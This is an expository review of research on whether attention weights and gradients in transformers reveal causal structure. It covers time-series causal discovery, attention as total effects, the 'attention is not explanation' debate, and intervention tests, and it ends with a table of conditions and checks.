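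The models with long windows also predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which averages out in a fit to a hundred points but not in an estimate from two. With a time step of 0.2 and noise of 0.1 in each coordinate, the level that worked best in their tests, a velocity estimated from two positions is typically off by about 0.7 per coordinate. A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has a speed of 1. Training only for prediction would therefore favor using many past positions, even though the true process depends on just the last two.

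## Recovering causal graphs from attention

Researchers know the true rule behind simulated orbits and grid walks, so they can check whether a model has learned it. Nobody knows the rule behind economic, climate or medical records, but some researchers hope to recover the causal graph of such data by training a transformer to predict the data and then extracting the graph from the network. They disagree about whether an attention weight represents a direct cause or the combined effect of one variable on another through all paths in the graph, and about whether it would be more useful to measure how the prediction responds to each input.

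A chain of three variables shows how much this choice matters. Suppose X₁ affects X₂ and X₂ affects X₃, each with a coefficient of 0.8, and every variable has its own independent noise with variance 1:

X₂ = 0.8X₁ + noise

X₃ = 0.8X₂ + noise

The causal graph has two edges, from X₁ to X₂ and from X₂ to X₃. X₁ affects X₃ only through X₂, so no edge joins X₁ and X₃.

### Gradients and direct causes

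*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* reads the graph from the model's predictions. The data are several variables measured over time, and the graph records which variable directly affects which other, and after how many steps. In the chain, for example, X₂ might respond to X₁ one step later, and X₃ to X₂ one step after that. The method relies on four main assumptions:

- **Conditional exogeneity:** there may be unmeasured influences on a variable, but once its direct causes are known, these influences must be unrelated to the other past measurements.
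- **No instantaneous effects:** every cause acts at least one time step before its effect.
- **Lag-window coverage:** the model's input reaches back far enough to include every direct cause.
- **Faithfulness:** effects never cancel so exactly that a real dependence disappears from the data.

Theorem 1 adds some technical conditions. One of them is that past values can occur in any combination within their ranges. Variable j at lag ℓ is then a direct cause of variable i exactly when

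E[(∂ log p(xᵢ at time t | past) / ∂(xⱼ at time t − ℓ))²] > 0

The derivative measures how the predicted distribution of variable i changes when one past value changes and all the others stay fixed. Squaring prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling, and E is the average over the data.

In the proof, a zero average implies that the past value adds no information about the target once the other past values are known. Conditional exogeneity guarantees that any past value that is not a direct cause adds none. A direct cause still adds information, whatever else is known, unless its effect cancels, which faithfulness rules out.

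In the chain, the best forecast of X₃ is 0.8 times the earlier value of X₂. Its derivative is 0.8 with respect to X₂ and zero with respect to X₁, even though X₁ and X₃ are correlated. Gradients therefore recover the two real edges and leave out the indirect one.

Interpreting the recovered edges as causal depends mainly on conditional exogeneity. In the earlier barometer example, falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. If the data contain no pressure readings, the needle's position improves the storm forecast, so the forecast's derivative with respect to it is not zero, and the method adds an edge from the barometer to the storm. Even a perfect forecasting model would produce this false edge, because the error comes from the missing variable.

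### What the simulations found

The paper's experiments tested the method on simulated series with known graphs. The baseline setup had ten variables, lags of up to five steps, linear effects and about three parents per variable on average. The transformers had one or four layers with four heads each, and each variable at each lag was a separate token.

To extract a graph, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a modified gradient that works backwards through the network and assigns each input a share of the prediction. They averaged the size of these shares over many samples and kept the highest-scoring candidates for each variable as its parents. The next table compares the resulting F1 scores with those of two established methods: PCMCI, which tests which variables remain related once others are held fixed, and VAR-LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects.

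| Effects in the simulated data | Transformer gradients | PCMCI | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Monotonic curves | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Piecewise linear and monotonic | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Neural network, noise added afterwards | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Neural network, noise mixed in | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Random guessing scores about 0.05 or less, so in every row the gradients contain a lot of information about the graph. But they clearly beat the older methods in only one row, and PCMCI was at a disadvantage on nonlinear data because it used a linear test here. The transformer's advantage was larger with many variables. With 100 variables and nonlinear effects, it scored 0.58, while the next best method scored 0.18.

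The transformer needed a lot of data when the graph changed over time. With a million samples and linear effects, F1 was 0.79 when the series switched between two graphs, 0.50 with five and 0.25 with ten.

F1 also fell when the researchers hid some of the variables that influence the system. The number of real edges in the table below is calculated from the other figures.

| Hidden variables | Real edges | False edges | Recall | Precision | F1 |
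|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 23 | 7.3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 20 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 13 | 16.7 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The paper attributes the decline to spurious links that the transformer learns when it cannot model hidden variables. The barometer shows that this can happen, but these figures have a simpler explanation. The real and false edges add up to about 30 in every row, as they would if a rule always picked three parents for each of ten variables. As hidden variables replace some of the visible parents, fewer real edges remain, so such a rule would pick more false ones.

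Recall stayed at 1.00, so the method still found every visible parent. Checking whether hidden variables also gave false edges high scores would require examining the scores themselves or using a rule that can pick fewer than three parents. DYNOTEARS, an older method that fits a sparse linear graph, produced no false edges in any of these tests, and its F1 stayed at 0.93 or above.

To handle hidden variables, the researchers passed the transformer's graph to a version of PCMCI that allows for them. This made the graph substantially more accurate, and starting from the transformer's edges greatly reduced the number of possibilities PCMCI had to search.

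### Raw attention in shallow and deep models

The paper also estimated the graph from raw attention weights. The resulting graphs were much more accurate in one-layer models than in deep ones, and agreed better with the gradient scores. In deep models, attention revealed little about the learned structure, although gradient-based relevance still recovered it.

This difference is plausible because each weight in a one-layer model corresponds to a single variable at one lag, whereas later layers attend to mixtures of tokens.

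Using shallow models is only a partial solution. Their attention was the most readable, but deeper models recovered the graph more accurately in the harder nonlinear and long-lag simulations when the researchers used gradients.

The gradient scores were highly correlated with how much the prediction changed when each input was raised by one standard deviation. The correlation was stronger on linear data, where the model had learned the graph more accurately. This is good evidence that the scores measure influence in the model, but concluding that they also identify causes in the data still requires the four assumptions.

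The transformer tended to give higher relevance scores to the latest time steps, even when the real parents were further back. A preference for recent tokens can therefore distort gradients as well as attention weights.

The theorem describes the true conditional distribution, so any model that fits this distribution well enough can be used, not only a transformer. In many of the simulations, a convolutional network, which has no attention, performed about as well as the deep transformer.

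Results were also mixed on three benchmark datasets based on real systems, where the paper compared a simplified transformer, with one layer and one head, to a two-layer network without attention. The transformer had a higher AUROC on traffic data (0.70 versus 0.63) but a lower one on air quality (0.87 versus 0.91) and medical data (0.72 versus 0.87). Attention may help a model fit complicated data, but the gradients are informative because of the fit.

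After large-scale pretraining, a model still needs to be fitted to the particular dataset. The researchers applied the same method to Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, on three linear datasets. Its forecasts were good but imperfect, and fine-tuning it on each dataset improved them and made the graphs more accurate.

### Attention as a table of total effects

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) interprets an attention weight as the total effect of one token on another along all paths, so a large weight need not correspond to an edge.

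They start from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise. In the linear case, this is

X = GX + U

where X lists the variables, U lists their noise terms, and Gᵢⱼ is the direct effect of variable j on variable i. Solving for X gives

X = (I − G)⁻¹U, with (I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + …

G covers direct effects, G² covers effects through one intermediate variable, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because no variable can affect an earlier one. For the three-variable chain, the table of total effects is:

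| | Effect of X₁ | Effect of X₂ | Effect of X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On X₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On X₂ | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| On X₃ | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |

X₁ has a total effect of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on X₃, although no edge joins them. The effects fall with distance, as they should under the second of the four claims about attention. But the table includes indirect effects, so treating each nonzero effect between two variables as an edge in the one-step graph would add a false edge from X₁ to X₃.

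This sum has the same form as the successor representation, but its rows point back from each variable to its ancestors, and its entries measure effects instead of expected visits.

An attention head's output, AV, has the same form as (I − G)⁻¹U. Rohekar and colleagues match the values to the noise terms and the outputs to the variables. They divide each row of A by its diagonal entry to undo the softmax's scaling, then use the result in place of (I − G)⁻¹. A head that encoded the chain exactly would have weights of 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41 in its third row, and dividing by 0.41 would give back 0.64, 0.8 and 1.

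Total effects can grow with distance. If both coefficients were 1.5, the effect of X₁ on X₃ would be 2.25, larger than either direct effect. Total effects can also be zero between variables joined by an edge. If X₁ also had a direct effect of −0.64 on X₃, it would cancel the indirect effect of 0.64. Attention weights are never negative, so a head cannot exactly represent a model with a negative total effect.

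### From total effects to edges

Rohekar and colleagues test for conditional independence to separate direct from indirect effects. They assume the noise terms are independent and have equal variance. Multiplying the rescaled attention matrix by its transpose then gives the covariance between every pair of tokens.

In the chain, the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is 0.45. Holding X₂ fixed reduces it to zero, so the test removes the edge between X₁ and X₃. The other two pairs remain correlated when the third variable is held fixed, so their edges stay. The causal mask sets the direction of each edge, from the earlier token to the later one.

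Trained attention rarely gives a correlation of exactly zero, so the method uses statistical tests. The tests treat each coordinate of the value vectors as one sample from the causal model and produce p-values. An algorithm then builds the graph one token at a time, allowing for hidden common causes. The method uses only the last attention layer and produces a separate graph for each head and each input sequence.

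The method can produce a graph even when the attention contains no information about the data. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, the rescaled table has a 1 in every unmasked position. The direct effects that would produce this table are 1 from each token to the next and zero everywhere else, so the method would find a chain.

This chain makes sense for the grid walkers described earlier, whose heads attend evenly to past moves, because each position is the previous position plus one move. The same chain would be meaningless if it came from an untrained head with nearly uniform attention, so a graph recovered this way needs a comparison with untrained models, like any other match between attention and a graph.

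The independence assumption is also doubtful in deep models. Earlier layers mix the tokens, so the values that reach the last layer may already be correlated. The poor results for raw attention in deep time-series models are another reason for caution, although they are not a direct test because those experiments treated each weight as an edge and did not use conditional-independence tests. Applying both methods to the same simulated series would be more informative.

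### Othello and chess

Rohekar and colleagues tried their method on models trained to predict the next move in Othello and chess. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips them to the player's colour. An earlier move can therefore make a later one possible. One illustrated game begins as follows:

| Move | What made it possible | Parents in the recovered graph |
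|---|---|---|
| 1 (Black) | The starting position | None |
| 2 (White) | The starting position, without move 1 | None |
| 3 (Black) | Move 1 had turned a disc black | 1 |
| 4 (White) | Move 1 had turned a disc black, and move 2 had added a white disc | 1 and 2 |

The recovered graph matches the rules of the game exactly. It also differs from the chain that uniform attention would give, so the head must have treated some earlier moves differently from others. But this is a single example of four moves, so it can't show how often the method succeeds.

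The wider test gave sequences of random legal moves to models trained on real games, in which the players were trying to win. Rohekar and colleagues scored their confidence in each graph from the p-values of the independence tests. A model was more likely to choose a legal next move when its attention encoded a causal structure with high confidence. When it chose an illegal move, its attention failed to capture a causal structure.

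This suggests that the structure in attention is related to how well the model follows the rules, but it doesn't show that the model uses that structure to find legal moves. An unfamiliar position might disrupt both the attention pattern and the prediction. Intervening on the attention weights, as in the swapping experiments with looped transformers, would test this more directly.

Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention captures only associations between tokens. To infer causes from these associations, they assume faithfulness and the causal Markov property, which says that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects. The gradient method makes much the same assumptions, so both methods depend on assumptions about the data that evidence from inside the network can't replace.

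### When several rules fit the same sequence

Both methods assume that each variable has its own noise. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences with no noise. Each number is the remainder when a fixed combination of the previous few is divided by 127. Under the rule "add the last two", for example, 100 and 50 are followed by 23.

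In one version, the whole sequence follows a single rule that the model must infer. In another, the rule can change at every step, and a tag indicates which one applies. Both versions mainly used rules that depend on the last two numbers, but attention was not limited to the numbers the rules require. In one model that had to infer the rule, a head attended to the number four places before the one the model was predicting.

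To test whether models that infer the rule needed these earlier numbers, Chen and colleagues replaced them with six random numbers. They then added two numbers that obeyed one of the rules and asked for the ninth. All five models were right at least 98% of the time, so they didn't need the earlier sequence to be valid.

They then varied the fifth number, four places before the answer, and kept the next three fixed. Accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 99.6% across the models and rules, so the models depended slightly on earlier numbers, but far less than a graph drawn from every visible attention weight would suggest.

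The same kind of test can also detect dependence on distant tokens. When tested with rule tags and entirely random numbers, all four models trained on complete sequences followed the correct rule every time. Chen and colleagues also trained four models on sequences with about 10% of the numbers masked. Two of these followed the rule perfectly, but the other two did so only 64% and 80% of the time, even though the test sequences were complete. Models attended to earlier numbers whether or not their training sequences had gaps, so the spread of attention alone would not have shown which models depended on those numbers.

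Without noise, a model can also use the wrong parents and still predict perfectly. Take the rule

qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₂ + qₜ₋₃

The number before qₜ follows the same rule, so qₜ₋₁ = qₜ₋₂ + qₜ₋₃ + qₜ₋₄. Substituting this into the first equation gives

qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄

This shortcut needs two numbers instead of three. A model that uses it depends on the number four places back, which is not a parent, and doesn't use two of the parents. On valid sequences, it makes the same predictions as the original rule.

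Chen and colleagues used attention to list the positions a model might be using, then gave the model unrelated random numbers and fitted a formula to its answers. The original rule and the shortcut give different answers on random inputs, so the formula shows which one the model has learned. One model used the original rule for its earliest predictions and switched to the shortcut once enough numbers were available. Another model, trained on the same task but with errors on the first prediction weighted 40 times as heavily, used the original rule throughout.

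The gradient theorem does not cover these sequences, because some combinations of past values can't occur in them. Noise would make the real parents easier to identify. If each number had its own random error, and we ignore the remainders, the shortcut would include errors from two steps instead of one. Its predictions would have twice the error variance of the original rule's, which would push training towards the real parents.

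### Tables without a time order

In a time series, direct causes come before their effects, which gives the edges their direction. A table of patient records may have no such order. A model that fills in the variable in one column can use both its causes and its effects.

Suppose a model has to predict X₂ in the chain from X₁ and X₃. The best prediction is

X₂ ≈ 0.49X₁ + 0.49X₃

The model should rely equally on the cause and the effect, so neither gradients nor attention would distinguish them. The variables useful for predicting X₂ are its Markov blanket, the smallest set that, once known, makes all other variables uninformative about X₂. In general, a variable's Markov blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

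*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that makes predictions from small tables. The paper cites earlier evidence that TabPFN's internal representations contain recoverable causal structure. That evidence concerns the model's internal vectors, so it doesn't establish that the attention weights form a causal graph.

Their own method instead learns a causal graph from the data, then uses it to bias the model's attention towards certain variables without retraining. It favours the target's Markov blanket if the input distribution has changed but the causal mechanisms have not, and the target's causal ancestors if the mechanisms may have changed.

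The chain shows why the choice depends on the type of change. Suppose the effect of X₂ on X₃ changes from 0.8 to −0.8 after training. The relationship the model learned for predicting X₂ from X₃ now has the wrong sign, while X₁ is as useful as before. A model that attends mainly to ancestors avoids relying on X₃, but it loses useful information if the mechanism has not changed.

On synthetic data with a changed distribution, the bias raised the AUROC of TabPFN's predictions by 0.011. The gain was 0.029 when Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the bias on data with the same kind of change as the test data. A random graph gave no improvement, and the gain grew as they revealed more of the true graph.

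The improvement is small, but the comparison with a random graph shows that it depends on the causal information and not just on changing the attention weights. TabPFN can therefore make some use of a causal graph that researchers add to its attention, but this result does not show whether its attention already contained one.

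## When an attention weight can be read as a cause

Reading an attention weight as a cause takes two inferences. The first is that if a head attends to a token, that token affects the model's output. The second is that if the model relies on a variable, changing that variable would change the outcome in the world.

Either inference can fail while the other holds. A head might put all its weight on the next token's true parent but copy nothing from it, so the weight matches a real dependency that the model doesn't use. In the earlier barometer example, a model can rely on the barometer reading even though the reading has no effect on the weather.

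### From weight to contribution

A head's output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is the transformed value, the vector at position j after the value-output map. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their transformed values have lengths 0.1 and 2. Their contributions then have lengths 0.07 and 0.6, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more than eight times as much.

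*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of Aᵢⱼf(xⱼ), the attention weight times the transformed value, instead of the weight alone. In BERT, the standard deviation of the transformed values' lengths was on average 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

For the separator token, larger weights tended to occur with shorter transformed values (rank correlation −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens), so the separator contributed little despite its large weights. This supports Clark and colleagues' view that attending to the separator is a "no-op", and it suggests how an attention sink can work. The softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a token with a short transformed value has little effect on the output.

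Rarer words also had longer transformed values (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). A graph model could in principle discount frequently visited nodes by giving them shorter transformed values, and its attention weights would not show it.

But length doesn't capture direction. Two contributions of length 0.6 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long contribution has no effect if later layers don't respond to its direction. Researchers at Anthropic account for direction in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They describe the residual stream using features from sparse autoencoders, then measure how much each head contributes to the link between a feature at one position and a feature at another. To do this, they multiply the attention weight by how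 strongly the head's value-output map turns the first feature into the second.

None of these measures gives the effect of changing the weight. Because the weights sum to one, raising one of them lowers the others. If the score for position j rises slightly, the head's output changes at the rate

Aᵢⱼ (f(xⱼ) − oᵢ)

The change in the head's output depends on how much the transformed value at j differs from what the head already produces. If all the transformed values are equal, the output is the same for any attention weights, so we can't infer what the head contributes even from a weight of 0.9.

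### From the head to the output

The head adds its output to a residual stream that already contains information from earlier layers. If the current position already holds the relevant fact, attending to another copy of it may change nothing. Later layers also operate on mixtures of tokens, and heads can cancel each other out, as they did in Yüksel and colleagues' experiments.

A model can therefore behave differently with almost the same attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines how a language model responds when told not to use a particular word. When the word was otherwise very likely, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 if the model used the word anyway and 0.012 if it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide differences in a few heads.

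### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers began arguing about the first inference before most of this work on graphs. Jain and Wallace (2019, *Attention is not Explanation*) found that attention weights in text models correlated poorly with two other measures of a word's importance: gradients, and the change in the prediction when they removed the word. They also shuffled the weights of trained models, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly unchanged. They often found such weights, and concluded that the originals did not explain the predictions.

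In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether a model's decision depends on the items it attends to most. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen item's weight. On four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases. In about 8% to 12% of cases, removing the top item changed the decision but removing the random item did not, so the largest weight did carry some information about importance.

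They then removed items one at a time until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, which mixes information between words before the attention layer, ranking the items by gradient beat ranking them by weight at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without an encoder, the weights generally did at least as well as the gradients. This suggests that mixing is a large part of the problem, because a weight on a mixed vector does not correspond cleanly to one word.

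In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence on correlations but disputed the argument based on alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without finding model parameters that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that this leaves too much freedom in choosing weights, especially when film reviews average 179 words and the output is a single number. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction even if others exist.

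They first checked how much attention matters in these tasks by retraining the model with the weights fixed as uniform. They then gave sets of weights to a simpler network that sees each word separately. Some sets came from a new adversarial method, which trains a complete model to attend differently from the original. The table shows F1 scores.

| Network and weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
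|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the original | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

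The simple network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights were not arbitrary. The adversarial weights were much less useful, except on the anaemia records. The simple network's success shows that the original weights identify useful words, but not that the original model depended on those words, since information can reach the model's output in other ways.

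On two further datasets of news articles, models with uniform attention weights performed almost as well as models with learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded these datasets from the rest of their analysis because a task that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains the model's decisions.

### Different patterns, same predictions

Both sides of that dispute relied mainly on experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, added a mathematical result about whole transformers. The transformers' task was to continue strings of nested brackets. After "( [ ]", only the round bracket can be closed, so the model has to find the last unclosed bracket. The obvious solution is a head that attends to that bracket.

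Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can instead attend equally to everything. In their proof, the first layer outputs each bracket's type and nesting depth. The second layer gives matching brackets opposite value vectors, so every completed pair cancels. In "( [ ]", the square brackets cancel and the round one remains. If several brackets remain, the feed-forward layers use their depths to find the most recent. Attention in the grid-walker models was similarly uniform, and opposite moves cancelled.

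The proof shows that such a solution exists, and in experiments ordinary training also produced many different patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starts and compared their attention tables on the same string of 16 brackets. The squared difference between two tables, summed over all entries, averaged 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random tables. Yet every model chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training.

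The average difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth. Constraining the rest of the network thus made the attention pattern much more predictable.

Some models generalized better than others, but most did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Models whose matching brackets cancelled more completely tended to do better, and training the models to ignore added pairs of matching brackets improved both cancellation and accuracy. Tests on unfamiliar inputs can therefore reveal differences in what models compute that attention patterns alone would not explain.

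### Which objections apply to graph models

Redundancy in the input is less of a problem in many graph tasks than in text classification. A review may contain dozens of words that indicate its sentiment, but an edge usually appears only once in a prompt, and the answer is one particular node. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling the attention weights changed predictions much more in the most open-ended of Jain and Wallace's tasks, answering questions about news stories.

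How much a vector mixes information from different tokens depends on the layer. A first-layer head in a graph model reads vectors that contain only a token and perhaps its position, much as in Serrano and Smith's models without encoders. Raw attention was also more accurate in the one-layer time-series models than in the deep ones. The objection applies fully to the later layers of maze and path-finding models.

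In some simplified models, the first inference holds by design. In Ildiz and colleagues' model, a token's predicted probability equals the total attention on its occurrences in the input. Nichani and colleagues fixed in advance what each head copies.

The strongest objection to reading graph-trained models this way is that different attention patterns can support the same predictions. Wen and colleagues' models, like most of the graph models, were small and trained on synthetic data with a known rule. Finding the expected pattern in one trained model doesn't show that the task requires it, and a model without it may still have learned the rule.

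### What each intervention proves

Interventions directly test influence in the model. The simplest is to ablate a head. In their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Kadem and Zheng explain that setting a head's output to zero is more likely to give later layers an unusual input than replacing it with its average.

If ablating a head lowers performance, the rest of the model depends on that head for the tested inputs. This doesn't identify which of the head's attention weights matter, because ablation removes all of them along with the values. If performance doesn't fall, another head may supply the same information, in which case removing both heads can have a large effect even though removing either one has little.

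Suppose two prompts differ in one edge, and we patch a head's output from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer changes to match the first, the head carries information about that edge. But the head's attention weights and values may both differ between the runs, so patching the whole output doesn't show which of them carries the information.

To separate them, the researcher can keep one fixed while the other varies. Suppose a head attends to two edge tokens, and each transformed value adds a certain amount to the score of one possible answer:

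| | Values from prompt 1: 2 and 0 | Values from prompt 2: 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from prompt 1: 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Weights from prompt 2: 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Changing only the weights lowers the score from 1.8 to 0.4, and changing only the values lowers it to 1.2, but changing both raises it to 2.6. The effects of weights and values aren't additive, so an experiment should start from each prompt in turn. Wu and colleagues did this with their looped transformers, and the answer often followed the weights, which is good evidence that the attention pattern itself influences the output in those models.

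Holding the pattern fixed doesn't explain why the head attends where it does. Kamath and colleagues address this by writing each attention score, before the softmax, as a sum over pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. In one example, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue a text that mentioned visiting "Aunt Sally" and stopped at "Aunt" in a later sentence. The heads that retrieved "Sally" appeared to attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

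They tested this by changing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where it affected the attention scores of the chosen heads. The values those heads copied stayed the same. Without this feature, the model stopped retrieving "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The feature therefore influenced the attention pattern, which in turn influenced the output.

The experiment required changing about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to produce the same effect. They suspect that later heads, when not frozen, compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves. If so, ablating one head could seriously underestimate its normal role.

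Their method explains attention scores better than it explains attention weights. A position's weight also depends on the scores of every other position, and they don't yet have an automatic way to find the features that keep a head from attending elsewhere.

Editing an edge in the input tests the whole model. If the answer changes appropriately, the model uses that edge somehow, but the test doesn't show which head or layer is involved. The test also has to account for alternative routes. In the four-node graph, removing the edge from B to D leaves D reachable from A through C, so a model that reads every edge correctly would still output that A can reach D.

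A token with almost no attention weight can also matter in such a test. Suppose a head attends to edges that start at A. It gives almost no weight to an edge from B to D, but changing that edge to start at A makes it match and may change the answer. The original weight describes only what the head retrieved from the original prompt.

A researcher can combine the two kinds of test by editing an edge, then restoring a head's original attention pattern while leaving everything else as it is in the edited run. If the original answer returns, the edge affected the answer through that pattern. Spies and colleagues tested a different link by changing the model's internal representation of a maze passage instead of the prompt.

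### A controlled test of graph-injected attention

Readers can also mistake a match between attention and a graph for the effect of a new method. In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) added a graph-based bonus to the attention scores in two layers of Flan-T5-small, a small pretrained language model. The graph linked concepts found in the passages supplied with each question. They trained only two numbers, which set how much link strength and the distance between concepts affected the scores.

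Before the graph was added, the model already gave more attention to pairs of tokens linked to concepts in the supporting evidence than to other linked pairs. Across 197 questions, the ratio averaged 2.759 with the bonus off and 2.758 with it on. All 200 test answers were the same with and without the bonus.

Token position explained part of the preference. Leaving out pairs within the same concept lowered the ratio to 2.29, and comparing only pairs at similar distances in the text lowered it to 2.03.

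The bonus averaged 0.002, while the ordinary attention scores had a standard deviation of 4.30. It typically changed the scores of possible output tokens by at most 0.006, far less than the usual gap of 0.93 between the two leading candidates at their closest point. Duggal and colleagues therefore multiplied the bonus to see whether a stronger one would help:

| Multiplier | Average bonus | Answers changed, out of 200 | F1 | Attention ratio |
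|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.188 | 2.759 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.188 | 2.758 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 2 | 0.188 | 2.748 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 9 | 0.190 | 2.648 |
| 1,000 | 1.957 | 122 | 0.157 | 2.257 |
| 10,000 | 19.57 | 136 | 0.111 | 2.445 |

Large changes in attention altered this model's output, so the weights did influence it. But the answers got worse, and attention shifted away from the supporting evidence. Strengthening attention along the graph's links therefore did not direct it to the links that answer the question.

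This result is weaker evidence against graph-based attention in general, because the model was small and mostly frozen, and it answered few questions correctly. The two trained numbers started at 0.01 and ended at 0.00999 and 0.00761, but the learning rate was only 0.00001, so training may have had little chance to find a useful bonus. Loveland and colleagues did improve node classification by adding a bonus between neighbours. Any such study still needs the same control, a measurement of attention with the method switched off, before the pattern can be attributed to the method.

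### From the model to the data

The second inference can fail even when the first is certain. Suppose a hidden variable U affects X today and Y tomorrow, as air pressure affects the barometer and then the storm:

X = U + noise

Y = U + noise

If U and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1, the best forecast of Y from X is 0.5X. A model that learns this rule depends on X, and ablation or patching would confirm it. But changing X directly in the real system would not change Y. If U becomes available as an input, the best forecast depends on U alone. Otherwise, the surest test is to set X at random in the real system and see whether Y changes.

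Effects that happen within one time step cause a different error. Suppose a shop's sales depend on the same day's temperature with a coefficient of 0.5, and each day's temperature is 0.8 times the previous day's plus noise. A model given only past days will forecast tomorrow's sales as 0.4 times today's temperature, so the recovered graph will contain an edge from each day's temperature to the next day's sales. Today's temperature affects tomorrow's sales only through tomorrow's temperature, so the graph shows an indirect effect as direct and misses the same-day edge.

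*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* suggests a partial remedy. It adds every possible same-step edge to the transformer's graph, then removes the edges the data don't support, using a statistical method that allows for same-step effects. More frequent measurements could also help by putting a cause and its effect in different time steps.

Redundant variables can make a model leave out a real cause. Suppose plant growth depends on water with a coefficient of 0.8, and the data also contain a meter reading that always equals the amount of water. Any two coefficients that add up to 0.8 give the same predictions. Training that favours small parameters would give each variable 0.4, while another model could put all 0.8 on the meter. Ordinary test data would not distinguish these models. Researchers need cases where the meter reading and the amount of water differ, such as when the meter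 is faulty. Random numbers similarly revealed which formula Chen and colleagues' sequence models had learned.

Limited data can produce both false and missing edges. With ten variables and five time lags, each target has 50 possible parents. If three are real and each of the other 47 has a 5% chance of passing a test, the graph will have an average of two to three false parents per target. The same test may also miss weak causes. In Yüksel and colleagues' models, the least important group of parents received almost no attention when the training set was small.

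*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* also ranks each target's possible parents separately for every sample. Real parents ranked higher on average, and their ranks varied less. This helps pick out the most reliable edges, but all the rankings come from one trained model, so a chance association it has learned may appear consistently across samples. Retraining on separate data is a stronger check.

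### Conditions and tests

The first six conditions below concern influence in the model, and the last four concern causes in the data. An attention weight is good evidence of a cause in the data only if both groups hold.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The head copies something useful from the position | Treating an attention sink as important | Multiply the weight by the transformed value, and check its direction as well as its length |
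| The position still represents one node or variable | Attributing mixed information to a single token | Use first-layer attention, or patch the vector at that position |
| The attention pattern affects the output | Treating one of many workable patterns as necessary | Change the pattern while keeping the values fixed |
| Other heads don't compensate | Concluding from an ablation that an important head does nothing | Ablate heads in groups, or freeze the other heads' patterns |
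| The pattern comes from the proposed mechanism | Crediting a new method with an existing preference | Repeat the measurement with the mechanism switched off |
| The pattern recurs across training runs | Mistaking an accident of initialisation for a feature of the task | Train again from several random starts |
| No hidden variable affects both the supposed cause and the outcome | Treating the barometer as a cause of the storm | Measure the hidden variable, or set the supposed cause at random |
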